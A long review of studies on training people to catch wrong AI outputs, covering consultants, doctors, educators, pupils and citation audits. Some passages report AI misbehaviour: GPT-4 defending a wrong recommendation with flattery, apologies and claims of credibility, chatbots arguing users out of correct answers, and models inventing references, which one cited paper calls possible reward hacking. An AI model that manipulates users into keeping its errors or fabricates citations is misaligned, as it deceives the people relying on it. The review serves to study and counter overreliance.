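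Like the Estonian pupils' text, the warning named a kind of task on which the model was weak. The strategy case was one of these tasks, and GPT-4's first answer to it was wrong, so even general suspicion would have helped. The warning still had no visible effect. The pupils became more suspicious, but consultants who heard a warning during a lesson on getting more out of GPT-4 seem, if anything, to have accepted more bad answers.

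BCG suggests that the training may have made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The practice session could have contributed because it used a case about the same company, with similar data. If GPT-4 got that case right, trainees had just watched it succeed at nearly the same task.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the results don't compare confidence or checking between the two groups. The best indirect evidence is that trained consultants spent nearly five minutes less on the strategy case than untrained ones with the same tool, although BCG's evaluation system gives no credit for finishing early. They were no faster on the shoe project, so the training didn't make them quicker at everything. Fewer checks would explain this pattern, but so would better prompts that produced a usable memo sooner.

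The grades offer little evidence for another possibility, that better prompts produced more convincing wrong analyses. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, the trained ones wrote advice no more coherent than the untrained ones did (p = 0.53), though only 105 people across all three groups chose wrongly. Chance is also a possible explanation.

Overconfidence is still a reasonable guess, and it would fit what happened after Rismani and colleagues' longer video about a writing assistant. An employer could test this cheaply by recording whether trainees open the source documents and asking how sure they are of their judgment before telling them the answer.

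### Asking the chatbot to defend its answer

The chat logs show how some of the consultants questioned GPT-4. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a follow-up study of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while working on the strategy case. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the full sample as 244, which matches the number of people who had GPT-4 for that case. On those figures, about 30% tried to validate its output in the chat. Others may have gone back to the interview notes, which would leave no trace in the logs.

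When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 usually gave a longer argument for the same recommendation. Its first replies added statistics and supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of more care, but kept the original conclusion. After further objections, it used a wider mix of arguments, including displays of calculation and claims of credibility.

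These consultants tried to check GPT-4's answer, but they compared it only with more text from GPT-4. BCG makes a similar point about the model's reasons, which many participants found convincing. GPT-4 produced those reasons after its recommendation, so they were not evidence of how it had reached the recommendation. The Estonian text's advice to ask for the reasoning has the same weakness.

Walsh reports that the researchers advise teaching staff to recognise persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat. The log study tested neither lesson. Outside checks should remain useful as models change. A newer model may change its answer more readily when a user objects, but a model that does so after every objection will also abandon right answers. Whether the model defends its answer or retracts it, the user can only find out what the interview notes say by reading them.

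### Doctors after a 20-hour course

The consultants had half an hour of training, mostly on prompting. Doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 of these doctors in the summer of 2025 for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself.

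Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers then scored each case without knowing which group the doctor was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each, for their final choice, and for sensible next steps.

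Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for first-choice diagnoses were also lower in the group with planted errors, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so those who read a flawed recommendation probably lost more than 28 points.

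The trial shows that wrong advice still does serious harm after 20 hours of training. It can't show how much harm the training prevented, because both groups had taken the course. If the same errors would have lowered untrained doctors' scores by 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the harm, but if the drop would have been 14 points, it prevented none.

To measure the benefit of the course, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with and without planted errors. The benefit would be how much less the errors reduced the trained doctors' performance than the untrained doctors', and this difference is harder to measure than either reduction alone. With 22 doctors in each group and the same variation between them as in the actual trial, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, compared with fewer than 6 in that trial. A trial of this size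 could miss the benefit of a course that helped a fair amount.

The trial also had no group without AI, so "harm" here means harm compared with good advice. An earlier trial by the same researchers, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough idea of how such doctors do without AI. In it, 58 trained doctors diagnosed up to six cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4o. They scored 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. Doctors who were given planted errors in the later trial scored 73.3%, so AI advice that was wrong in half of the cases may still have been better than none. However, the two trials used different doctors, so a direct comparison is risky.

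Everyone in the earlier trial had taken the course, so the trial measures the value of GPT-4o to trained doctors, not the value of the training. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave GPT-4 to American doctors who had not taken such a course. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that these doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *From Tool to Teammate* reports one proposed explanation, that the doctors lacked skill in prompting. If so, the 20-hour course might explain why AI helped the doctors in Pakistan so much more.

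Different baselines may also explain the gap. The American doctors already scored 74% without GPT-4, so they had much less room to improve than doctors who scored 42.6%. The trials also used different models. These two results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from training.

In both trials the model working alone outscored the doctors who used it, by 11.5 points in Pakistan. GPT-4o raised the trained doctors' scores, but they must still have left some of its good advice unused. They beat GPT-4o in 31% of cases, according to a statement from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), where the lead researcher works. These cases tended to involve warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model had missed. A course for these doctors would have to make them better at telling the model's good advice from its bad advice, not just raise or lower their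 trust in it.

### Help at the moment of decision

The group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an addition to the training. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

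Training had evidently left room for improvement, and a signal that differed from case to case helped further. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the overall accuracy figure, because doctors saw both or neither. It may also overstate how well the method works, because three other models have a good chance of spotting a serious error that researchers plant in one model's answer. Several models often share a real error, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

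In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) gave 13 Spanish family doctors only a 30-minute orientation to an AI assistant's interface, then had them hold 260 consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not.

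The 17-point difference could be chance (p = 0.09), and the study had no trained group, so it can't show whether courses help. The 38.8% is still useful to evaluators because it shows that doctors and models often make the same mistakes independently. Counting every match with a wrong suggestion as overreliance would therefore attribute to the AI errors the doctors would have made anyway.

### What university teachers did after their course

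Most evaluations of training stop on the last day, often with a questionnaire. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 18 months of records from people who had taken an online course called AI for Learning. The course takes about nine weeks at four hours a week and teaches people who work in higher education what AI can and can't do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the responses.

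Halfway through the course, participants build a chatbot for their own work by writing instructions in plain language. Typical chatbots tutor a subject or answer questions about course rules. The platform stores the instructions and every conversation. The 87 educators built 214 chatbots, and 36 reached real users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the instructions and all 17,407 messages, and the researchers checked a tenth of the classifications by hand.

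These educators were checking a system whose answers other people would use, which is a different job from checking one answer. More professionals now have this job. The records show which lessons people applied.

| What the course taught | Support in the building tool | Share of chatbots with it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the users and their situation | Slot in a template | 90% |
| Give the chatbot a role | Slot in a template | 88% |
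| Set out the steps it should follow | Slot in a template | 87% |
| Say what it must not do | Stock line in a template | 50% |
| Include worked examples | None | 31% |
| Tell it to reason step by step | None | 2% |

Educators seem to have put much of the course into practice through the template, but they often accepted the text it already contained. Where they had not written their own instructions on style, 96% of the chatbots kept the stock line unchanged. The last row matters less than it appears to, because current models commonly reason through a problem without being told to.

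Educators applied the lessons about limits less well. All the educators who edited the template described something the chatbot should do, but only 9.6% of their instructions mentioned hallucination. Most educators tested their chatbots, with a median of three conversations each. But only 14% of the chatbots went through repeated rounds of testing and revision, and 61% of those tested had all their tests on a single day.

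Educators also did too little testing for misuse. They had tried 91% of the ordinary uses that people later made of the chatbots, but only 6 of the 23 unwelcome ones (26%), such as demanding the finished answer from a tutor or asking it to ghostwrite an essay. Some of the worst failures followed from this. In 92% of the cases where chatbots gave away answers they were supposed to withhold, their instructions already forbade it, but the educators hadn't tried to break that rule.

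Among the 36 chatbots in use, those that were tested more did not have fewer failures. The sample is too small to show whether more testing helps, but the result makes sense if people repeated tests that the chatbot was always going to pass. Xiao, Wang and colleagues had no test before the course and no comparison group, so they can't tell which habits the course created. The educators might have tested ordinary uses just as thoroughly without the course.

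### Teaching use and checking together

Training people to use a tool and training them to check its output compete for the same hours, and the two may have opposite effects on trust. An employer could reasonably teach only use if the tool handled nearly all of the staff's work well. Half an hour of such training gave the consultants a small gain on the shoe project, but it didn't protect them on a case that looked like ordinary work. Staff can't always tell beforehand whether the tool will handle a task well.

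Some prompting skills also make checking easier. A consultant could have asked GPT-4 to list every passage in the interviews that counted against its recommendation, and then read those passages in the original notes. The model may leave out the crucial passage, so for an important decision the consultant should read the notes in full. A course could teach each prompting technique together with the check it makes possible.

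The educators' records suggest putting the check into a form that people fill in while they work. They mostly completed the slots that needed their own content and left ready-made text alone, so the form should contain nothing that a busy person could simply leave in place. For consultants it might ask for four things:

Trainees can say which brand they would choose from the documents alone, and why. They can then identify the document most likely to contradict the AI's answer, copy the sentence from it that matters most, and state what they have not checked.

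The first question takes the longest to answer. For the strategy case it might use up most of the 12 minutes that the trained consultants saved, so it suits only work where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The last question lets people skip minor checks, and the answer shows the next reader what was left unchecked. This form is an untested illustration. Its main risk is that staff will ask the AI to fill it in.

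Training also needs to mix cases the tool gets right with cases it gets wrong, so that a single success or failure in practice doesn't settle people's view of it. Medical schools have started to try this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by an exercise with a built-in chatbot.

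Some of the training should come after staff have started using the tool. Before launch, trainers have to guess which errors people will meet, and the educators guessed badly about how others would use their chatbots. Xiao, Wang and colleagues recommend taking test cases from the failures of earlier groups, with one test conversation for each kind of misuse. An employer could do the same with wrong answers that staff have reported. A second session a few weeks after launch could use those its attendees had accepted.

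## Practising on flawed outputs with feedback

People who accept a chatbot's wrong answer at work often never find out, because the mistake may surface weeks later, or a colleague may correct it, without anyone connecting it to the chatbot. In practice sessions, learners judge a series of outputs, some of them wrong, and find out straight after each one whether they judged it correctly. Researchers had already tried this approach with older automated aids, letting people see an aid fail before they relied on it.

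Feedback of this kind might make learners better at telling correct outputs from flawed ones, or it might teach them only how often this system is wrong, which would make them more or less willing to accept its outputs in general. What they learn about its error rate goes out of date when the model changes, so a trainer has to know which effect a session is having.

### What untrained people do with wrong answers

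Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how untrained people treat wrong answers from a chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot running GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

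The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, compared with 45.8% for people without it. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

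Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the experiment recorded only people's answers, not how they reached them, and some may have checked the reasoning and found it convincing. They also had no reason to expect a popular chatbot to be wrong half of the time, and following it would have served them well at its usual error rate. It is more worrying that following wrong answers didn't reduce their confidence, because this means they had noticed nothing that would make them check next time.

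In the second experiment, with 485 people, half of the participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6% of the hurried participants were right, compared with 46.9% of the others. The time limit didn't reliably change how well people chose which of the chatbot's answers to follow. Hurried participants followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, and the others followed 74.6%. But when hurried participants rejected a wrong answer, they usually replaced it with another wrong one. Under time pressure, regular users of the chatbot were correct 71.3% of the time when it was right and 12.1% of the time when it was wrong.

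### Paying for accuracy and marking each answer

The third experiment came closest to training. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and saw immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The rest received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
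| Rejected the chatbot when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Estimated d' | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows count only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and the estimate of d' treats each group's rates as if they came from one person. Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and also followed more right ones. General suspicion can't produce that pattern. This result is much better than that of the Estonian pupils' text, but people still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted.

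Discrimination probably improved because participants tried harder, not because they learned much about the chatbot's errors. The bonus and feedback raised scores by 22 points on the puzzle that people solved without any chatbot (last row), more than on the others. Many people can solve these puzzles if they try. In the group given the bonus and feedback, nearly nine in ten of those who rejected a wrong answer went on to find the right one, whereas most of the Estonian pupils who rejected wrong advice did not.

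Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. Comparing the groups puzzle by puzzle would give a hint, because a bonus can work from the first puzzle and feedback only from the second. If most of the gain came from the bonus, an employer who copied only the feedback would see much less improvement. No one tested the participants again later without the bonus or feedback, so it is unknown whether the gain lasted beyond the seven puzzles.

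### Feedback without the bonus

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback without paying people for right answers. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, one at a time, and answered each again, giving a reason. The experimenters told half of the students the correct answer after each discussion.

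For each student, the chatbot argued for the right answer in either all of the first four discussions or none of them. The fifth discussion was about a question the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and in it the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

| Chatbot's record in the first four discussions | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
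|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students who had heard the chatbot make four wrong arguments in a row were not reliably harder to mislead than those who had heard four right ones. With feedback, students quickly learned whether to trust the chatbot, which helped them if it had been wrong and harmed them if it had been right. Two-thirds of those who had just seen it proved right four times let it talk them out of something they knew.

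A trainer who shows staff a new tool succeeding several times in a row, and confirms each success, may therefore make them more likely to be misled by its next error. BCG's trainers may have done something similar if GPT-4 handled their practice case well.

The students didn't learn to judge the arguments themselves. In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback after every discussion. On the last question, which they felt unsure about, the chatbot persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a difference well within chance. They did better on questions where they already felt confident. Across this experiment and a second one without feedback, the chatbot changed the minds of 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong in the first discussion, before the chatbot had a track record.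 Jones and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a question have little to test an argument against.

The results of the two sets of experiments are consistent if feedback mainly affects effort and trust. Marks and money can make people use a check they can already do, such as working through a sum. On a physics question they can't answer, people can learn from marks only how good the adviser has been so far. A session meant to make people better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones therefore also needs to teach a way of checking, or give learners materials to check against.

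### A helper that did the checking

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab in which people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, and a chatbot gave them feedback. Each person judged four items alone, then discussed them with the chatbot, which had already checked them by searching the web and examining the pictures. The chatbot argued for the correct verdict and gave evidence. Participants could revise their answers, and then judged new items without help. They repeated this two and four weeks later. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 finished and stayed in the analysis.

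The researchers had tested the chatbot and discarded the items it misjudged, so its verdicts gave people immediate and nearly perfect feedback. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average while people had its help, but the gain didn't carry over. On new items that people judged just after the discussions, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the fall came from people taking fake items for real.

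The test at the start of each session, before any contact with the chatbot that day, is a cleaner measure of what people had learned. Scores on it were 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The larger fall of 15 points on the tests after the discussions may be partly due to fatigue, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an MIT article about the research, Conner-Simons describes the 15-point fall as a decline from before the study started, but both of the tests compared were taken after a session with the chatbot.

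The study had no group that judged the same news without a chatbot, so it doesn't establish that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgement. People might have got worse anyway, through boredom or because the later items happened to be harder. But the study gives good reason to doubt that repeatedly showing people correct verdicts, even with evidence, teaches them to reach such verdicts themselves. One participant said of the chatbot's checks across sources, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process". About a quarter of the participants became more convinced over the month that the chatbot was teaching them, while the group's unaided scores were flat or falling.

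Rani and colleagues also looked at how the chatbot talked to people. Those whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did somewhat better on fake items afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), although they had done slightly worse during the discussion. Danry, one of the two lead researchers, concludes that chatbots that "tell" foster reliance and chatbots that "ask" help people learn. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence. The researchers classified 21 kinds of conversational move, so a correlation with a p-value this close to 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already thinking hard.

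### Pupils who did the judging

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school attended a two-hour workshop. They were taught how language models work and fail, then discussed common problems in the models' output as a class. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if needed. They could see at once whether their prediction had been right, but the paper describes no answer key or marking, so they had to decide for themselves whether the reply was good enough.

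Two days later, the trained pupils and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | 0.022 |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% | 0.385 |
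| Asked a follow-up question after using a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | below 0.001 |
| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 0.040 |
| d' for telling good prompts from vague ones | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.150 |

The clearest effect was on follow-up questions. Trained pupils were twice as likely to ask one when a vague prompt had produced a poor answer, and those who did so tended to write better final answers. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct. The gain in d' might be due to chance, so the workshop may have done more to make pupils act on doubts they already had than to help them spot vague prompts. Acting on doubts is also worth teaching, as the hesitant chatbot users in Liu and colleagues' experiment showed.

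Control pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own wording got noticeably worse answers, but trained pupils who did so did not. If that difference is real, practice in rewriting prompts also reduced the harm from rejecting good ones.

These results are less secure than the p-values suggest. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, so the trained classes may have been better at science from the start. The analysis did not account for pupils in one class sharing a teacher and a level, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of scheduling at the end of the school year. The gain was also small, at 1.1 points out of 20.

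Clerc and colleagues also deliberately left an important part of verification out of the workshop: checking facts against outside sources. A pupil who asks the chatbot a second question is still relying only on the chatbot, as the consultants were when they asked GPT-4 to defend its advice. The follow-up questions helped because the usual fault was a missing detail in the request, but they would be less useful against a confident false statement.

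### Running a practice session

No experiment has tested a session that combines all these elements. The plan below is for staff who use an AI assistant to answer customers' refund questions, like the staff in the earlier example. Its numbers are illustrative.

The best practice material comes from the assistant's own mistakes on the company's questions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) points out that a type of question is worth including if it comes up often and the assistant often gets it wrong. Suppose that 15% of replies concern exceptions to the refund policy and a fifth of those are wrong, while only 1% of all other replies are wrong. Staff who closely checked every reply about an exception would read 15 replies in 100 and see about 78% of the errors. If the assistant's mistakes follow no such pattern, a lesson about patterns will mislead staff. The paper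 also notes that an earlier attempt to teach people a model's weak spots did not make them more accurate when they worked with it.

Trainers will usually have too few real mistakes to practise on and will have to plant some. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes classroom software that did this automatically. Without telling the pupils, it rewrote some of a chatbot's replies to be factually wrong but still fluent and in the same style. It did so only when a pupil had written weak instructions for the chatbot, and it stopped once the instructions improved. This rewards good instructions, but pupils could also conclude that a well-instructed chatbot makes no mistakes, so planted errors should also appear when the instructions are good.

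The errors should also include omissions, and staff must be able to find every error using the policy manual. Some correct replies should look odd, for instance because they quote a rare but genuine exception. Otherwise staff can score well by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

**Setting the share of errors.** If the assistant is wrong in 2% of its replies, a set of 20 real replies has only about a one-in-three chance of containing any error at all. A session needs more, but the students who saw feedback took only four discussions to change how much they trusted a chatbot. Staff who meet errors in half of the replies may leave with a distrust that doesn't suit the real tool. The trainer should say at the start that the session contains extra errors and give the real rate. The share can also fall as the session goes on:

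| Part | Replies | Wrong | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Manual, checklist, discussion after each reply |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | Manual, correct verdict after each reply |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | Manual only, results at the end |

At two minutes a reply, this takes about 50 minutes, not counting discussion. The errors should come in an unpredictable order and never after a long run of confirmed successes.

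For each reply, staff choose to accept it, reject it or say that they can't tell, and they give a reason. They commit to their choice before seeing the verdict. "Can't tell" needs to be the right choice at least once. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), a study of calculus students, some problems withheld a fact that students needed, so the correct response was "not enough information". At work, staff who don't have enough information to judge a reply should ask a supervisor.

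Staff should also write down the reason, preferably the sentence in the manual that settles the question. Written reasons help identify people who reject a wrong reply because its tone seemed off, and so score a point without learning anything useful. A menu of reasons would be quicker to mark, but it would also show staff where to look. The calculus researchers compared a menu with free writing that a language model marked immediately, and found that writing explanations with this feedback improved students' explanations on new types of problem. Writing takes longer, so each session can cover fewer replies.

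Trainers should tell staff straight away whether they judged a reply correctly, as happened for the participants who improved in the experiments. If someone was wrong, the trainer should hold back the explanation for a minute and send them back to the manual with a hint, such as which chapter to look in. Otherwise the trainer does the check for them, as the MIT chatbot did. Staff should see separate running totals for wrong replies accepted and right replies rejected, because a single score would hide that they were becoming too suspicious.

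Discussion seems to work better in small pieces. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), trainee therapists got AI feedback on practice conversations. They engaged about nine times as much with prompts that asked them to reflect on a single remark and showed the AI's suggestion beside their own words as with prompts at the end of a session. More engagement may not mean more learning, and the trial changed the timing and the display together, so their effects can't be separated. But a trainer can easily use a similar comparison for refund replies, by showing a right and a wrong reply to the same customer side by side and asking which detail in the manual makes one of them wrong.

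At least one exercise should use the live assistant. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot that could argue changed students' minds 42% of the time in the last discussion, compared with 17% for a bare statement that an answer was correct. Staff who practise only on printed replies will not have experienced that pressure. Trainers could ask them to hold a correct position, with the manual open, while the assistant argues against it.

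### Taking the help away

A checklist or a trainer's hint can improve scores during a session without changing what people do afterwards. Trainers in other fields deal with this by "fading". They give full support at first, then remove it in stages so that learners take over each step.

Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered a test of fading with 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. The students learned to make career decisions in four weekly 45-minute sessions. Within each group of four classes that shared a teacher, a computer randomly assigned one class to use a language model with a checklist called TRACE, one to use only the model, one to use only the checklist, and one to use neither.

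TRACE takes students through a decision in five steps. They define the decision, review the evidence and what is uncertain, consider the alternatives and their consequences, settle how to weigh them, and then act and update. Students got full prompts for each step in the first session, shorter ones in later sessions, and only a cue by the end. Five days after an assessment with the support still available, they worked through a new scenario without the model or the checklist.

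Another test measured reliance directly. Students who had trained with the model all received the same advice on ten cases, without a checklist. Some of the advice was right. The rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, clashed with the person's values, or lacked information needed for a decision. To pass a case, a student had to take a suitable action, reach a sound final judgement and give an adequate explanation. A student who distrusts everything will score badly, because some of the advice is correct.

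Random assignment within teachers avoids the main weakness of the French study, and the four conditions make it possible to separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of using AI. But Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, more than three months after data collection finished. Registering a trial in advance normally prevents researchers from choosing the outcomes that look best once they have seen the data. Xiong writes that an internal plan had fixed the two main outcomes and that the marking key was final before recruitment, but the plan is not public, so readers cannot check this.

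Attrition was also uneven. Of the 120 students who had used both the model and the checklist, 114 took one of the tests of AI advice, compared with 103 of the 120 who had used only the model. If weaker students were more likely to miss the test, the model-only group would look better than it was, and the trial would understate the checklist's value. With only six classes in each condition, one unusual class could also shift the result substantially.

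The registration contains no results. A clear success would be evidence for a fading checklist rather than for feedback, because the registration doesn't describe telling students after each case whether they had judged the advice correctly. A trainer can use the same method in the refund session by cutting the checklist from full questions to a single reminder over a few weeks, then removing the reminder and recording whether staff still open the manual for replies about exceptions. If they stop, the checklist should stay in the tool they use every day.

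## Teaching people to check facts and citations

Staff in a refund practice session can find every answer in one manual, but people who use a chatbot to write a report, an essay or a legal brief usually have to find the evidence themselves. They can't rely on the chatbot's citations alone, because a cited source may not exist, may have different authors from those in the reference, or may not support the sentence that cites it.

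Such errors often get published. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found invented references in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, found invented citations in 53, all of which had passed peer review.

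### How often models invent references

For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. In 55.4% of responses, the models named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The five models released in 2026 did better, but they still invented a paper in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in only 31.8%. This test may be harder than ordinary use, because the original reference in 50 of the passages was itself invented, so a suitable real paper may not have existed.

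Three other audits from 2026 set different tasks. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models by asking for references in four academic fields. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by asking for references in 40 areas of computer science. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web links in answers from models that can search.

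| Audit | Web search | Share invented, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | No | 10–98% of responses |
| Naser | No | 11–57% of references |
| Xu and colleagues | In some runs | 14–95% of references |
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | 3–13% of links |

The ranges are so wide that a trainer who quotes a single figure will probably mislead people about the tool they use. Much of the variation comes from differences between models, and small ones generally do worse, but trainers can more easily turn some of the other causes into advice.

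Web search seems to help, although the last row is not directly comparable with the others. Rao and colleagues counted a link as invented only if it led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, held no copy, so they did not count working links to irrelevant pages. More searching did not always mean fewer invented links. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links in ordinary search mode and 13.3% in "deep research" mode, which writes long reports from many searches. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from search, but they switched it on through an outside service that may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

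Models without search are most accurate when they cite works that many other texts mention. In Naser's audit, models invented 26.6% of references in AI and language processing and 50.1% in structural engineering. Xu and colleagues found that the share of invented references rose with publication date, from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. Warning readers about recent or specialised references would therefore give them the kind of specific condition that the Estonian pupils lacked.

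The wording of a request also affects how often models invent references. All ten models Naser tested invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, and none gave formal references unless the prompt requested them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open models with and without a request for citations. The request sharply raised the rate of invented citations in models that had been further trained as assistants. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. Adding "include references" to a prompt may therefore make an answer less reliable if the model can't search.

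Auditors also differ over what counts as an invented reference. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled a real record and called anything below 80 a hallucination. By that measure, the rate across the ten models was 42%. With a cut-off of 65 it falls to 17%, because most of the references that failed closely resembled real papers. Refusals can also lower a model's measured rate. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in Topaz and colleagues' audit, at 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to name a paper in 52.1% of them. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Older figures, such as the 55% that a 2023 study reported for GPT-3.5, are for models that few people still use.

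### What to check, and in what order

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) sorts citation errors by how hard they are to find. A title search exposes most invented works. Comparing the reference with an index's record reveals altered details. When the reference is correct, someone has to read the work to see whether it supports the claim. The procedure below starts with choosing what to check, then follows that order.

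| Step | What to do | Rough cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the claims | Mark each statement that would change the conclusion if it were wrong | 5 minutes a report | Errors in unmarked statements, and facts the text leaves out |
| Does the work exist? | Search for the exact title in Google Scholar, PubMed or a library catalogue | 1 minute a reference | Real works with wrong details or cited for the wrong claim |
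| Are the details right? | Compare authors, year, journal and identifier with the index's record | 1 minute a reference | Correct references to works that don't support the claim |
| Does the work support the claim? | Find the passage and the result behind it | 5–20 minutes a claim | Mistakes in the work itself |
| Do independent sources agree? | Search for the question in neutral words | 10–30 minutes a claim | Mistakes that all the sources share |
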